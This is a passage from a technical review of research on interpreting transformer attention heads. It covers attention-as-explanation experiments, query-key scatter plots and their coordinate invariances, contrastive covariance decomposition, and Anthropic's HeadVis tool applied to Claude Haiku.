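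Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter most by other measures. They measured how much the output changes when a word is removed, and the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and the predicted class. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the model's BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. A BiLSTM's hidden state at one word also contains information about the other words, so the weight on that state is not simply a weight on that word.

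In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights at random, and in many texts the output barely changed. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within a small tolerance of its original value (0.01 for classification). For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review the same 0.01 probability of being positive. Such alternatives were common, except in medical records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words settle the diagnosis.

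In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Changing larger weights sometimes affected the output more, but in many cases a ranking based on gradients predicted the effects better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to how much each input matters to the model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had produced the alternative weights separately for each text, after training, and without the part of the network that computes attention. No model had learned to compute them. The task also made alternatives easy to find, because the film reviews in the data average 179 words and the output is a single number, so many different sets of weights give the same result.

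Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They set aside the two news tasks, since attention cannot explain much in a model that barely uses it. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely from copy to copy, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

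Next, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results with weights fixed in advance. If the BiLSTM's weights identify important words, using them should help this network too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
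| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row is a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They found such models, including one that reached an F1 of 0.906 on long film reviews with very different weights. Outside the anemia task, however, the adversary's weights did not guide the simple network well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights contain real information about which words matter, but conceded that researchers should not expect them to give the one true reason for a prediction.

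The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, mainly about what counts as an explanation. Their experiments also provide little direct evidence about transformers. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads in 12 layers, and after the first layer every hidden state may contain information from earlier tokens. A heat map of one of its heads is even less directly connected to the final prediction than a heat map of a BiLSTM classifier's only attention step.

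More recent work on language models supports a middle position. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a passage's influence as the effect of deleting it on the probability of the model's answer. Averaging the weights of all heads can predict this influence very badly. They instead learn one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head:

$$\text{influence of passage } s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

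Here $a_h(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ puts on the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients were fit by deleting random passages from training examples and measuring the effect. On new examples, the formula predicted influence about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for each example. In one example from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, one head attended to the three field-goal distances that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Heat maps contain usable evidence about influence, but learning which heads to trust required experiments on the model.

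In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark by up to 2, in every head and layer of language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The largest increase raised the attention weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not change reliably in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, and showed signs of getting worse in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA. In OPT-1.3B, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out.

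Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive. But that information can reach other positions only through attention. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that giving a whole class of tokens more weight in all heads at once does not help. They also confirmed the increase in weight only for tokens five positions back, but looked for effects on predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

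### Weights as points in a triangle

Heat maps show weights as colours, but for very short texts they can also be positions. The blog post *Attention on the Simplex* treats each row of a heat map as a point. Weights $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ over three tokens are never negative and sum to one, so they determine a point in a triangle with corners $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, one per token:

$$\text{point} = a_1c_1 + a_2c_2 + a_3c_3$$

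If one token has all the weight, the point lies on that token's corner. If the weights are equal, it lies in the centre. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 put it fairly near the first corner. A three-token text has three rows, so it gives three points. The table shows idealised versions of three kinds of head in a model that processes text from left to right.

| Head | Weights from token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | In the triangle |
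|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the first token | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | All three points on the first corner |
| Copies the previous token | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Two points on the first corner, one on the second |
| Averages all tokens so far | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | A corner, the middle of a side, and the centre |

The first token can only attend to itself, so its point is the same for every head. Real heads come close to the other corners but don't reach them, because the softmax gives every token that a head can attend to a weight above zero.

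Replacing the triangle's corners with the three value vectors turns the formula above into the average that the head computes, so the triangle shows without distortion how the head mixes its values. The post suggests measuring distances between rows with the Fisher–Rao metric, which counts a given change as larger when the weight is small. In a row of two weights, changing one from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as about four times as far as changing it from 0.50 to 0.51. This suits comparing probability distributions, but both changes move the head's output by the same amount, since each transfers 0.01 of the weight from one value vector to the other.

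With four tokens, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. The points span one fewer dimension than the rank of the weight matrix. The post misapplies this rule to a head that divides its attention equally between the first token and the current one. It describes a flat triangle, but the head produces a small solid tetrahedron.

Five tokens would need four dimensions, and 1,000 tokens would need 999. Different texts are also hard to combine in one drawing, because each corner stands for a token in a particular text. The triangle plots finished attention weights, so it shows how the head distributed its attention but not why.

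### Queries and keys in one scatter plot

Queries and keys have the same number of dimensions however long the text is, so a researcher can plot vectors from many texts together. *AttentionViz* does this for BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, a transformer that treats square patches of an image as tokens. For each head of a language model, it draws the queries and keys of 200 sentences as about 10,000 dots. A grid of 144 small plots shows every head at once.

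For such a plot to be useful, each query should lie close to the keys it attends to. The squared distance between a query and a key is

$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert k\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$$

If all keys have the same length, the key nearest to a given query has the largest dot product with it. Similarly, the output partition is a Voronoi diagram if all token vectors have the same length. In real heads, key lengths vary and the queries often lie far from the keys, so the tool makes two adjustments before it projects the vectors.

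First, it adds the same vector $v$ to every key, choosing $v$ so that the centre of the key cloud moves onto the centre of the query cloud. This leaves the attention weights unchanged:

$$q\cdot(k_j+v) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot v$$

The softmax cancels the extra term $q\cdot v$ because it is the same for every key. The tool then multiplies all queries by a number $c$ and divides all keys by $c$, which leaves every dot product unchanged. It chooses $c$ to make distance track the dot product as closely as possible, giving more weight to nearby pairs. Finally, it flattens the result with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, which add their own distortions.

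The measure of success is the rank correlation between cosine distance and the dot product, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have larger dot products. The averages were −0.94 for BERT, −0.79 for GPT-2 and about −0.88 for two versions of ViT. These averages may overstate how well the plots reflect attention. The calculation pools all the query-key pairs in a head, but the softmax only compares keys for the same query, so part of the correlation could come from differences between queries that have no effect on the weights. The correlation also uses cosine distances from before the t-SNE or UMAP projection, and distances in the projected plot can track the dot product less well.

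In several heads in BERT's third layer, the dots form spirals. Colouring them by position in the sentence shows that one spiral runs from the first tokens on the outside to the last on the inside, and line diagrams confirm that each token in this head mostly attends to the next. In other heads, the dots form many small clumps, and tokens attend even more strictly to nearby positions. Where queries and keys largely overlap, tokens tend to attend to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word. In some later layers, the dots form bands, a pattern that appeared only with pairs of sentences. The start, middle and end of the text receive the most attention in these cases, perhaps because the head separates the two sentences.

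In ViT, one head arranges grey patches by brightness and another arranges coloured patches by hue. A third separates striped patterns by the width and angle of their stripes. Four heads in the early layers each attend to the neighbouring patch on one side: left, right, top or bottom. Heads in slightly later layers attend along a whole row or column.

Many of GPT-2's heads, especially in later layers, put most of their weight on the first token of the text. This surprised all the researchers who tried the tool, although an earlier study had suggested that heads attend to the first token by default when nothing relevant is present. One researcher asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The line diagrams partly address this concern because they show the exact weights for individual sentences.

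### Which parts of the plot are arbitrary

The tool can move and rescale the clouds because the weights do not depend on the clouds' position or size. For the same reason, a gap between the original clouds cannot be used to infer anything about attention. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the weights unchanged, and in GPT-2 and BERT it is equivalent to changing the key bias. Adding a vector $u$ to every query can change the weights, because it adds $u\cdot k_j$ to the scores, which differs from key to key.

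Plots of query and key lengths can easily mislead. In GPT-2, queries are on average 4.59 units shorter than keys, compared with a difference of 0.41 in BERT, and none of the researchers interviewed could explain why. Choosing a different $c$ would remove the difference without changing any attention weights. The difference in length may still matter during training, since a later study linked very large queries and keys to instability.

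Uniform scaling is only one example of a much larger freedom. Let $\Lambda$ be any invertible matrix, and replace every query $q$ with $\Lambda q$ and every key $k$ with $\Lambda^{-\top}k$, where $\Lambda^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q^{\top}\Lambda^{\top}\Lambda^{-\top}k = q\cdot k$$

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this for a standard attention layer. In a two-dimensional example, a map divides the first coordinate of the query by ten and multiplies the first coordinate of each key by ten.

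| | Original | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
| First key | (3, 1) | (30, 1) |
| Second key | (1, 3) | (10, 3) |
| Dot products with the query | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
| Cosine between the keys | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Distances from the query | 2.2 and 1.0 | 29.9 and 10.0 |

The keys now point in nearly the same direction, and both lie far from the query, but the head behaves exactly as before. If a cloud of keys extends in every direction, some map makes it equally wide in all of them, so PCA has no distinct first principal component. Even the exact plot of queries and keys in Mahajne and Moldwin's model could be stretched this way without changing a prediction. Keys that coincide still coincide after such a map, points on a straight line stay on one, and all dot products between queries and keys remain the same.

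Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that lengths, cosines and principal components of keys describe one way of writing the model's parameters, not the function the model computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about any measurement that uses only a head's query matrix or only its key matrix. The correlation between the two matrices also depends on how the parameters are written. It was 0.94 in one ViT head where patches attend to themselves. If the two matrices were identical, $W_{QK}$ would be symmetric, and no choice of $\Lambda$ can change that symmetry. But a suitable $\Lambda$ could bring the correlation near zero in the same head, so a low correlation in another head would not rule out the same behaviour.

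Rotary positions, the rotations that LLaMA models use to represent position, reduce this freedom. They rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key, and each pair turns at its own speed as the position increases. Yao and colleagues show that when all the speeds differ, the only maps that preserve every score rotate and scale each pair separately. A 64-dimensional head still has 32 independent scale factors, which can change the lengths and cosines of its keys. Adding the same vector to every key before the rotation does change the weights, because the rotation turns that vector differently at each position.

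Training produces one particular set of parameters, so the shape of a trained model's key cloud is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion has to show that the shape recurs across training runs. The choice of parameters can also matter in practice. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, uses the cosines between tokens' keys to decide which tokens to discard, so it could discard different tokens from two models that compute the same function. KeyDiff may still work well, and Yao and colleagues dispute only the use of such cosines to explain why.

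They propose a distance between keys that avoids the problem:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[qq^{\top}]\,(k_1-k_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[(q\cdot k_1 - q\cdot k_2)^2\big]$$

This is the squared change in the dot product when one key replaces the other, averaged over the queries that the head receives. Neither an invertible map nor a vector added to all keys affects it. Like the Fisher matrix for final states, it measures a difference between keys by its effect on the next step.

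### Isolating the feature behind a match

A large dot product does not show which properties of the two tokens produced it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for the part of the product that depends on one chosen property, such as whether an item belongs to the queried category.

They start by collecting many queries and pairing each one with two keys. The first key, $k_+$, matches the query in the chosen property, and the second, $k_-$, does not. In their toy experiments, the two keys are otherwise alike. For each pair, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a square matrix $qk^{\top}$. They average the matrices for matched and mismatched pairs and subtract:

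$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^{\top}]$$

They call the two averages covariances, although they do not subtract the means first. The diagonal entries of $qk^{\top}$ add up to the dot product of $q$ and $k$, so the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average amount by which a match raises that dot product. Contributions from other properties cancel because they are the same in both averages.

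Suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates, the first for colour and the second for shape, and that each is $1$ or $-1$ at random. To isolate colour, $k_+$ has the same first coordinate as the query and $k_-$ has the opposite one. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The only nonzero singular value is 2, and it links the colour direction of the queries to the colour direction of the keys. In a real head, these directions will not line up with the coordinates, but the singular vectors still identify them. One set of singular vectors spans a subspace of the queries, and the other a subspace of the keys. Lee and colleagues set the dimension of each subspace to the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

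### Tests on a head with known features

Lee and colleagues tested the method on single attention heads that they trained to find an item in a list of 16. Each item had two hidden codes and one of ten labels. The head received one item's two codes, written differently, and had to attend to that item and output its label. The codes were strings of $1$ and $-1$ in one version of the task and random numbers from a normal distribution in another. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions and reached 99% accuracy, except for 8-dimensional heads with normally distributed codes, which reached about 85%.

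When the two codes together fit within the head's dimensions, the method recovered each code's length. For a code of three signs, PCA of the recovered subspace shows the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys in the same clusters.

They then tested whether the head uses these subspaces. They took the keys of the correct item $a$ and another item $b$, and exchanged only the parts that lie in the recovered subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the new keys are

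$$k_a' = k_a + P(k_b-k_a), \qquad k_b' = k_b + P(k_a-k_b)$$

Over 51,200 test samples, exchanging the parts for both codes moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Exchanging parts in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. This comparison is less informative when the two codes take up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random subspace of that size then contains almost the whole key.

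The method fails when the codes need more dimensions than the head has. The head then stores them in superposition, parts of one code interact with parts of the other, and the recovered dimensions no longer match the true ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the head can tolerate this interference because the softmax gives most of the weight to the highest score. No one knows how often such superposition occurs in large language models, so a tidy subspace in one of them could be only part of a feature or a mixture of several.

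Even without superposition, a head may divide information differently than the researcher does. When the toy heads had enough dimensions, they represented each coordinate of a continuous code as a separate feature, since the coordinates were independent. The method still returned the whole code as one subspace, because that was the property Lee and colleagues had asked about.

### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

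Lee and colleagues next studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each listing items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then naming a category, and selected the three heads that most favoured the items in that category. Each of five categories needed only one dimension. In a PCA plot of the combined five-dimensional subspace, the first axis separates queries from keys, and the next two group queries and keys by category in matching arrangements. With 13 categories, related ones such as countries, states and cities lie near each other.

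In 1,000 test prompts, swapping the five-dimensional parts of two keys moved attention from an item in the requested category to an item in another category. This swap had a much larger effect than swapping the parts in random subspaces, but some attention stayed on the original item, so the head must also use other features.

In Lee and colleagues' second task, the model had to remember which object is in which box. For example, it reads that the jam is in box Z and later has to say where the jam is. Earlier research had found that models can find the right box using the order of the pairs, such as "the second pair", or the identity of the object. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each and found nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they compared the box in the right place in the sequence with the other boxes. To isolate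 identity, they changed which object the question was about and compared the two corresponding boxes. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

They also found interpretable, low-dimensional subspaces in Qwen 3-4B and ran the same kinds of swaps there. The Llama and Qwen tests change keys inside the model, so they provide stronger evidence than the clusters alone. But they measure only where the head attends, not whether the final answer changes.

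### How much of a score remains unexplained

The subspaces also make it possible to split a score into parts. Lee and colleagues divide each query into a component for order, a component for identity and a remainder:

$$q\cdot k_j = q_{\text{order}}\cdot k_j + q_{\text{identity}}\cdot k_j + q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k_j$$

For one example prompt, they draw the three parts as coloured bars above each token. In this head, identity contributes more than order, possibly because its subspace has more dimensions. The bars also show errors that can't be seen in the final weights, such as an order component that favours the wrong box. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the method counts the shared part as order because it removes the order component first.

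Part of the score remains unexplained, but Lee and colleagues show this only for the example and give no average over many prompts. The height of the unexplained bars is also hard to interpret, because the remainder affects attention only if it differs between tokens.

This method also has the coordinate problem. Adding a vector to every key leaves $\Delta C$ unchanged, because the vector contributes equally to the matched and mismatched averages. But an invertible map changes $\Delta C$ to $\Lambda\,\Delta C\,\Lambda^{-1}$. This preserves the exact rank and the sum of the diagonal but changes the singular values, so the 99% rule could return a different number of dimensions. The swaps and the coloured bars also use perpendicular projections, which depend on angles that the map can change. Rotary positions restrict the possible maps in Llama and Qwen but don't remove the problem. Repeating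 the swaps after several such maps would show how much the results depend on the model's coordinates.

A researcher also has to know which property to test before collecting the matched and mismatched pairs. One way to find candidates is to browse a head's behaviour over many texts with a tool such as HeadVis. Other researchers have avoided choosing a property in advance by using features from sparse dictionaries, which have to be trained first.

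## Inspecting a single head across a large body of text

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic released HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads. In the paper *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They report that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what one would expect from its behaviour on a narrow task.

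### What HeadVis draws

The tool opens with a scatter plot with one dot per head. The user chooses the axes and colours from properties such as the layer and several precomputed scores, then looks for heads with extreme values. One of the precomputed scores is the induction score. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to the B and makes B more likely to come next. The induction score is the average weight a head puts on these earlier B tokens in ordinary text.

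Choosing a head brings up sample texts in ten groups, ranked by the head's largest attention weight. Each token is coloured by the largest weight it gives to a single token, and pointing at a token shows where its attention goes. The ranking ignores the first position in each text because heads that attend to the first token by default would otherwise have it at the top of every list.

A third view uses PCA. HeadVis selects the token pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors, $a_{ij}W_{OV}\bar{x}_j$, and plots their queries, keys and outputs separately. Selecting by output length leaves out pairs where the head attends strongly but writes almost nothing. Luger and colleagues treat clusters in these plots only as a source of hypotheses, because the directions of greatest variance may have no effect on the attention score.

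The last view splits an attention score into contributions from features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the hidden state at each position as a sum of features from a sparse dictionary, plus a bias and an error. Let $\phi_\alpha$ be the direction of feature $\alpha$ and $f_\alpha(i)$ its strength at position $i$. The score is linear in the query's hidden state and in the key's, so multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

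$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} f_\alpha(i)\,f_\beta(j)\;\phi_\alpha^{\top}W_{QK}\,\phi_\beta \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

HeadVis lists the largest terms with a description of each feature. It splits the head's output in a similar way, pairing features at the attended token with features that the output strengthens at the attending token. The Haiku dictionary has 10 million features, and anything it doesn't capture goes into the error terms, which have no description.

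The open release contains less than Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic's *headvis* repository has the complete display, but only skeletons of the programs that run a model and collect its attention, with instructions for finishing them. Users have to supply their own sparse dictionary to get attributions. Luger and colleagues list two missing functions: entering one's own text, and ranking all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens. The repository includes a specification that users could follow to write the first themselves. Anthropic does not maintain the code, but the public website Neuronpedia has adopted the tool. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

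### Matching rhymes and copying literally

Luger and colleagues started with induction heads. Those in early layers mostly match identical tokens, while those in middle layers also match related tokens. Some heads match words across languages, and others match antonyms or family terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score misses many of these matches because it counts only exact repetitions.

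One head of this kind works on poetry. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so this can't be ordinary induction. The attributions show that a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's output pairs a feature for the current line break with one that promotes a line break as the next token. The QK circuit therefore matches by sound, while the OV circuit copies just as it does in an ordinary induction head.

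### One head with three behaviours

An earlier Anthropic study examined an early-layer head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the same head also connects the pieces of years and long words. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In "interpretability", it connects "ability" to "interpret".

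The three behaviours form separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues coloured the points independently of the PCA, using simple rules about the tokens, such as a three-digit number directly after a "1". Most of the sample texts they looked at fitted one of the three descriptions.

Even in this clear case, the attention patterns and attributions both suggested too wide a range of years, 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed text, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Each attribution explains the score for one input, so the attributions did not give a rule for untested years.

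### One cloud without clusters

Kamath and colleagues found heads that help Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. In one example, the model is asked when the Second World War ended and has to choose between (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A query feature that is active when the model is about to answer such a question interacts with a key feature for a correct answer, and the head copies the label of the option it attends to. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

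When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads in HeadVis, none of its top examples were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. In the cases they examined, which included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant to what came next. Each case used different features, however, so it is unclear whether this is one behaviour or many similar ones.

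They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix sends in nearly the same direction. They found features for relevant content in other settings, although these were almost perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely connected to a year feature were all about years.

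Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. They also compare keys using cosines, which depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues' distance between keys would be a sounder measure.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head is in a middle layer and attends mostly between tokens for places, people and teams. Its sample texts were confusing. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although Kidd is better known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

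To test this systematically, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ranked the cities at random would rank the foreign city first 20% of the time.

The query and key vectors show how the head does it. Luger and colleagues collected a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key.

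| Average cosine | Country and its own cities | Country and foreign cities |
|---|---|---|
| In the residual stream | 0.17 | not reported |
| Between queries and keys | −0.47 | 0.01 |

The head's query and key matrices reverse the relation between a country and its cities, so a match lowers the score. An invertible map of the queries and keys could change the size of each cosine in the bottom row but not its sign, because the map preserves their dot products.

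This mechanism accounts for only part of the head's behaviour. Many sample texts had no odd one out, and some had nothing to do with places. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. The most important feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at the key, even though "a" has no connection with Zambia.

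Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the weight on "a":

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| The 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Names connected with Zambia nearly eliminated the attention, as the hypothesis predicts. But most other countries also received much less attention than Ivory Coast, so the fact that Ivory Coast is not the country under discussion explains only part of the original 0.87.

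To find out how the Zambian feature had reached "a", they ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to "Chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso" and wrote the Zambian features at "a". A heat map of the later head labels its column only "a", so it doesn't show what an earlier head has added there. This investigation depended on the two functions missing from the open release.

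### Why heads can have several meanings without superposition

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how common polysemantic heads are. They trained a sparse dictionary on the outputs of each attention layer in the smallest GPT-2 and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

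They checked one head without using the dictionary. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete web addresses. In separate tests of the two tasks, removing this head's output raised the loss more than removing that of any other head in the layer. The overall estimate is less certain, because it rests on human judgement about which features are related. Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, and such a head might also have ten features that look unrelated.

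Unlike a polysemantic head, a polysemantic neuron must share its meanings with other neurons. A neuron adds $n_u w_u$ to the residual stream, always along the same direction $w_u$. If the neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, later layers receive the same signal in both cases and can only tell them apart using other neurons. Storing a meaning across several neurons like this is called superposition.

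A head can write in up to $d_h$ independent directions. Suppose a head has two-dimensional values and produces $(1, 0)$ when it attends within a year and $(0, 1)$ when it attends to a line break. Its output matrix turns these into two different vectors in the residual stream. A later layer can read one without the other, and needs no other head to do so. Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head works like this or shares its behaviours with other heads.

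### Matches that need several dimensions

A single behaviour can also be hard to draw because its QK circuit compares several properties at once. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended with "Aunt Mary", and the model correctly continued with "Sue". Two matches contributed to the attention on "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little.

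A head with one-dimensional queries and keys could not produce this pattern. Write $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for what the two properties add to the query, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for what they add to the key. In one dimension the score is

$$(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(\beta_1+\beta_2) = \alpha_1\beta_1+\alpha_2\beta_2+\alpha_1\beta_2+\alpha_2\beta_1$$

The last two terms are the mixed pairs, and they can't both be zero while the two genuine matches are nonzero. With two dimensions, each property can have its own coordinate, which leaves only $\alpha_1\beta_1+\alpha_2\beta_2$.

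Luger and colleagues suggest that most behaviours may need only two to six of a head's dimensions, but that some could need nearly all of them. Researchers have little experience interpreting these high-dimensional behaviours. A better choice of unit or a larger dictionary might not help, because the behaviour itself would be complicated.

### Competition between keys

An attribution explains the score of one query-key pair, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other keys. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. For example, A could score 6, B could score 3 and the first token of the text could score 0.

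| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| A absent | – | 0.953 | 0.047 |

The attributions for B are the same in both rows, although its weight changes by a factor of 20. Conversely, a feature pair that adds the same large amount to every key's score appears important in the attributions but has no effect on the weights, because the softmax cancels it.

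A researcher can compare the attributions at all positions to look for such effects. Kamath and colleagues had no way to find the important ones automatically, and Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads rely on this kind of priority rule.

### Three ways to split an attention layer

If one head mixes several behaviours, or several heads share one, researchers need smaller or differently chosen units. Kissane and colleagues took the simplest approach. They joined the outputs of all heads in a layer into one vector and trained a dictionary to rebuild it from a small number of features. In the smallest GPT-2, fewer than 20 features were typically active at a time, and they could interpret an average of 80% of the features they sampled.

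Kissane and colleagues also used the features to suggest why GPT-2 has several induction heads that seem redundant. Two of them, in layer 5, differed in how much repeated text they needed. When they shortened the repeated part to a single token, one head's average weight on the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43. But the dictionary receives outputs computed after the attention weights are applied, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does.

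Multi-token transcoders include the movement of information between tokens. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained them on an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features each. A feature $k$ has a strength $z_k(j)$ at each source position, a direction $w_k$ that it writes, and a learned coefficient $c_{kh}$ for every head. The output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_{j\le i}\sum_h c_{kh}\,a^{h}_{ij}\,z_k(j)\Big)\,w_k$$

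where $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that the model's own head $h$ puts on position $j$. A researcher can therefore see both where a feature starts and where it arrives. One feature, for instance, attends to surprising tokens, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The transcoder still takes the attention weights from the original model without explaining them.

Low-rank sparse attention learns new attention weights. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to replace the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active per token. Each small head writes in only one direction, and groups of 64 share the same queries and keys. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found small heads that respond to particular numbers in sums. For "36+62=", one responds to a first number between 27 and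 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

He and colleagues compared the small heads with dictionary features by asking GPT-4o to describe each unit from examples and then predict its behaviour from the description. In 24 comparisons, the small heads did better in six and worse in three, with no clear difference in the other 15.

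| | Source of the attention weights | Can explain where the model attends |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary on attention outputs | The original heads | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | A learned mixture of the original heads | No |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New queries and keys | Partly |

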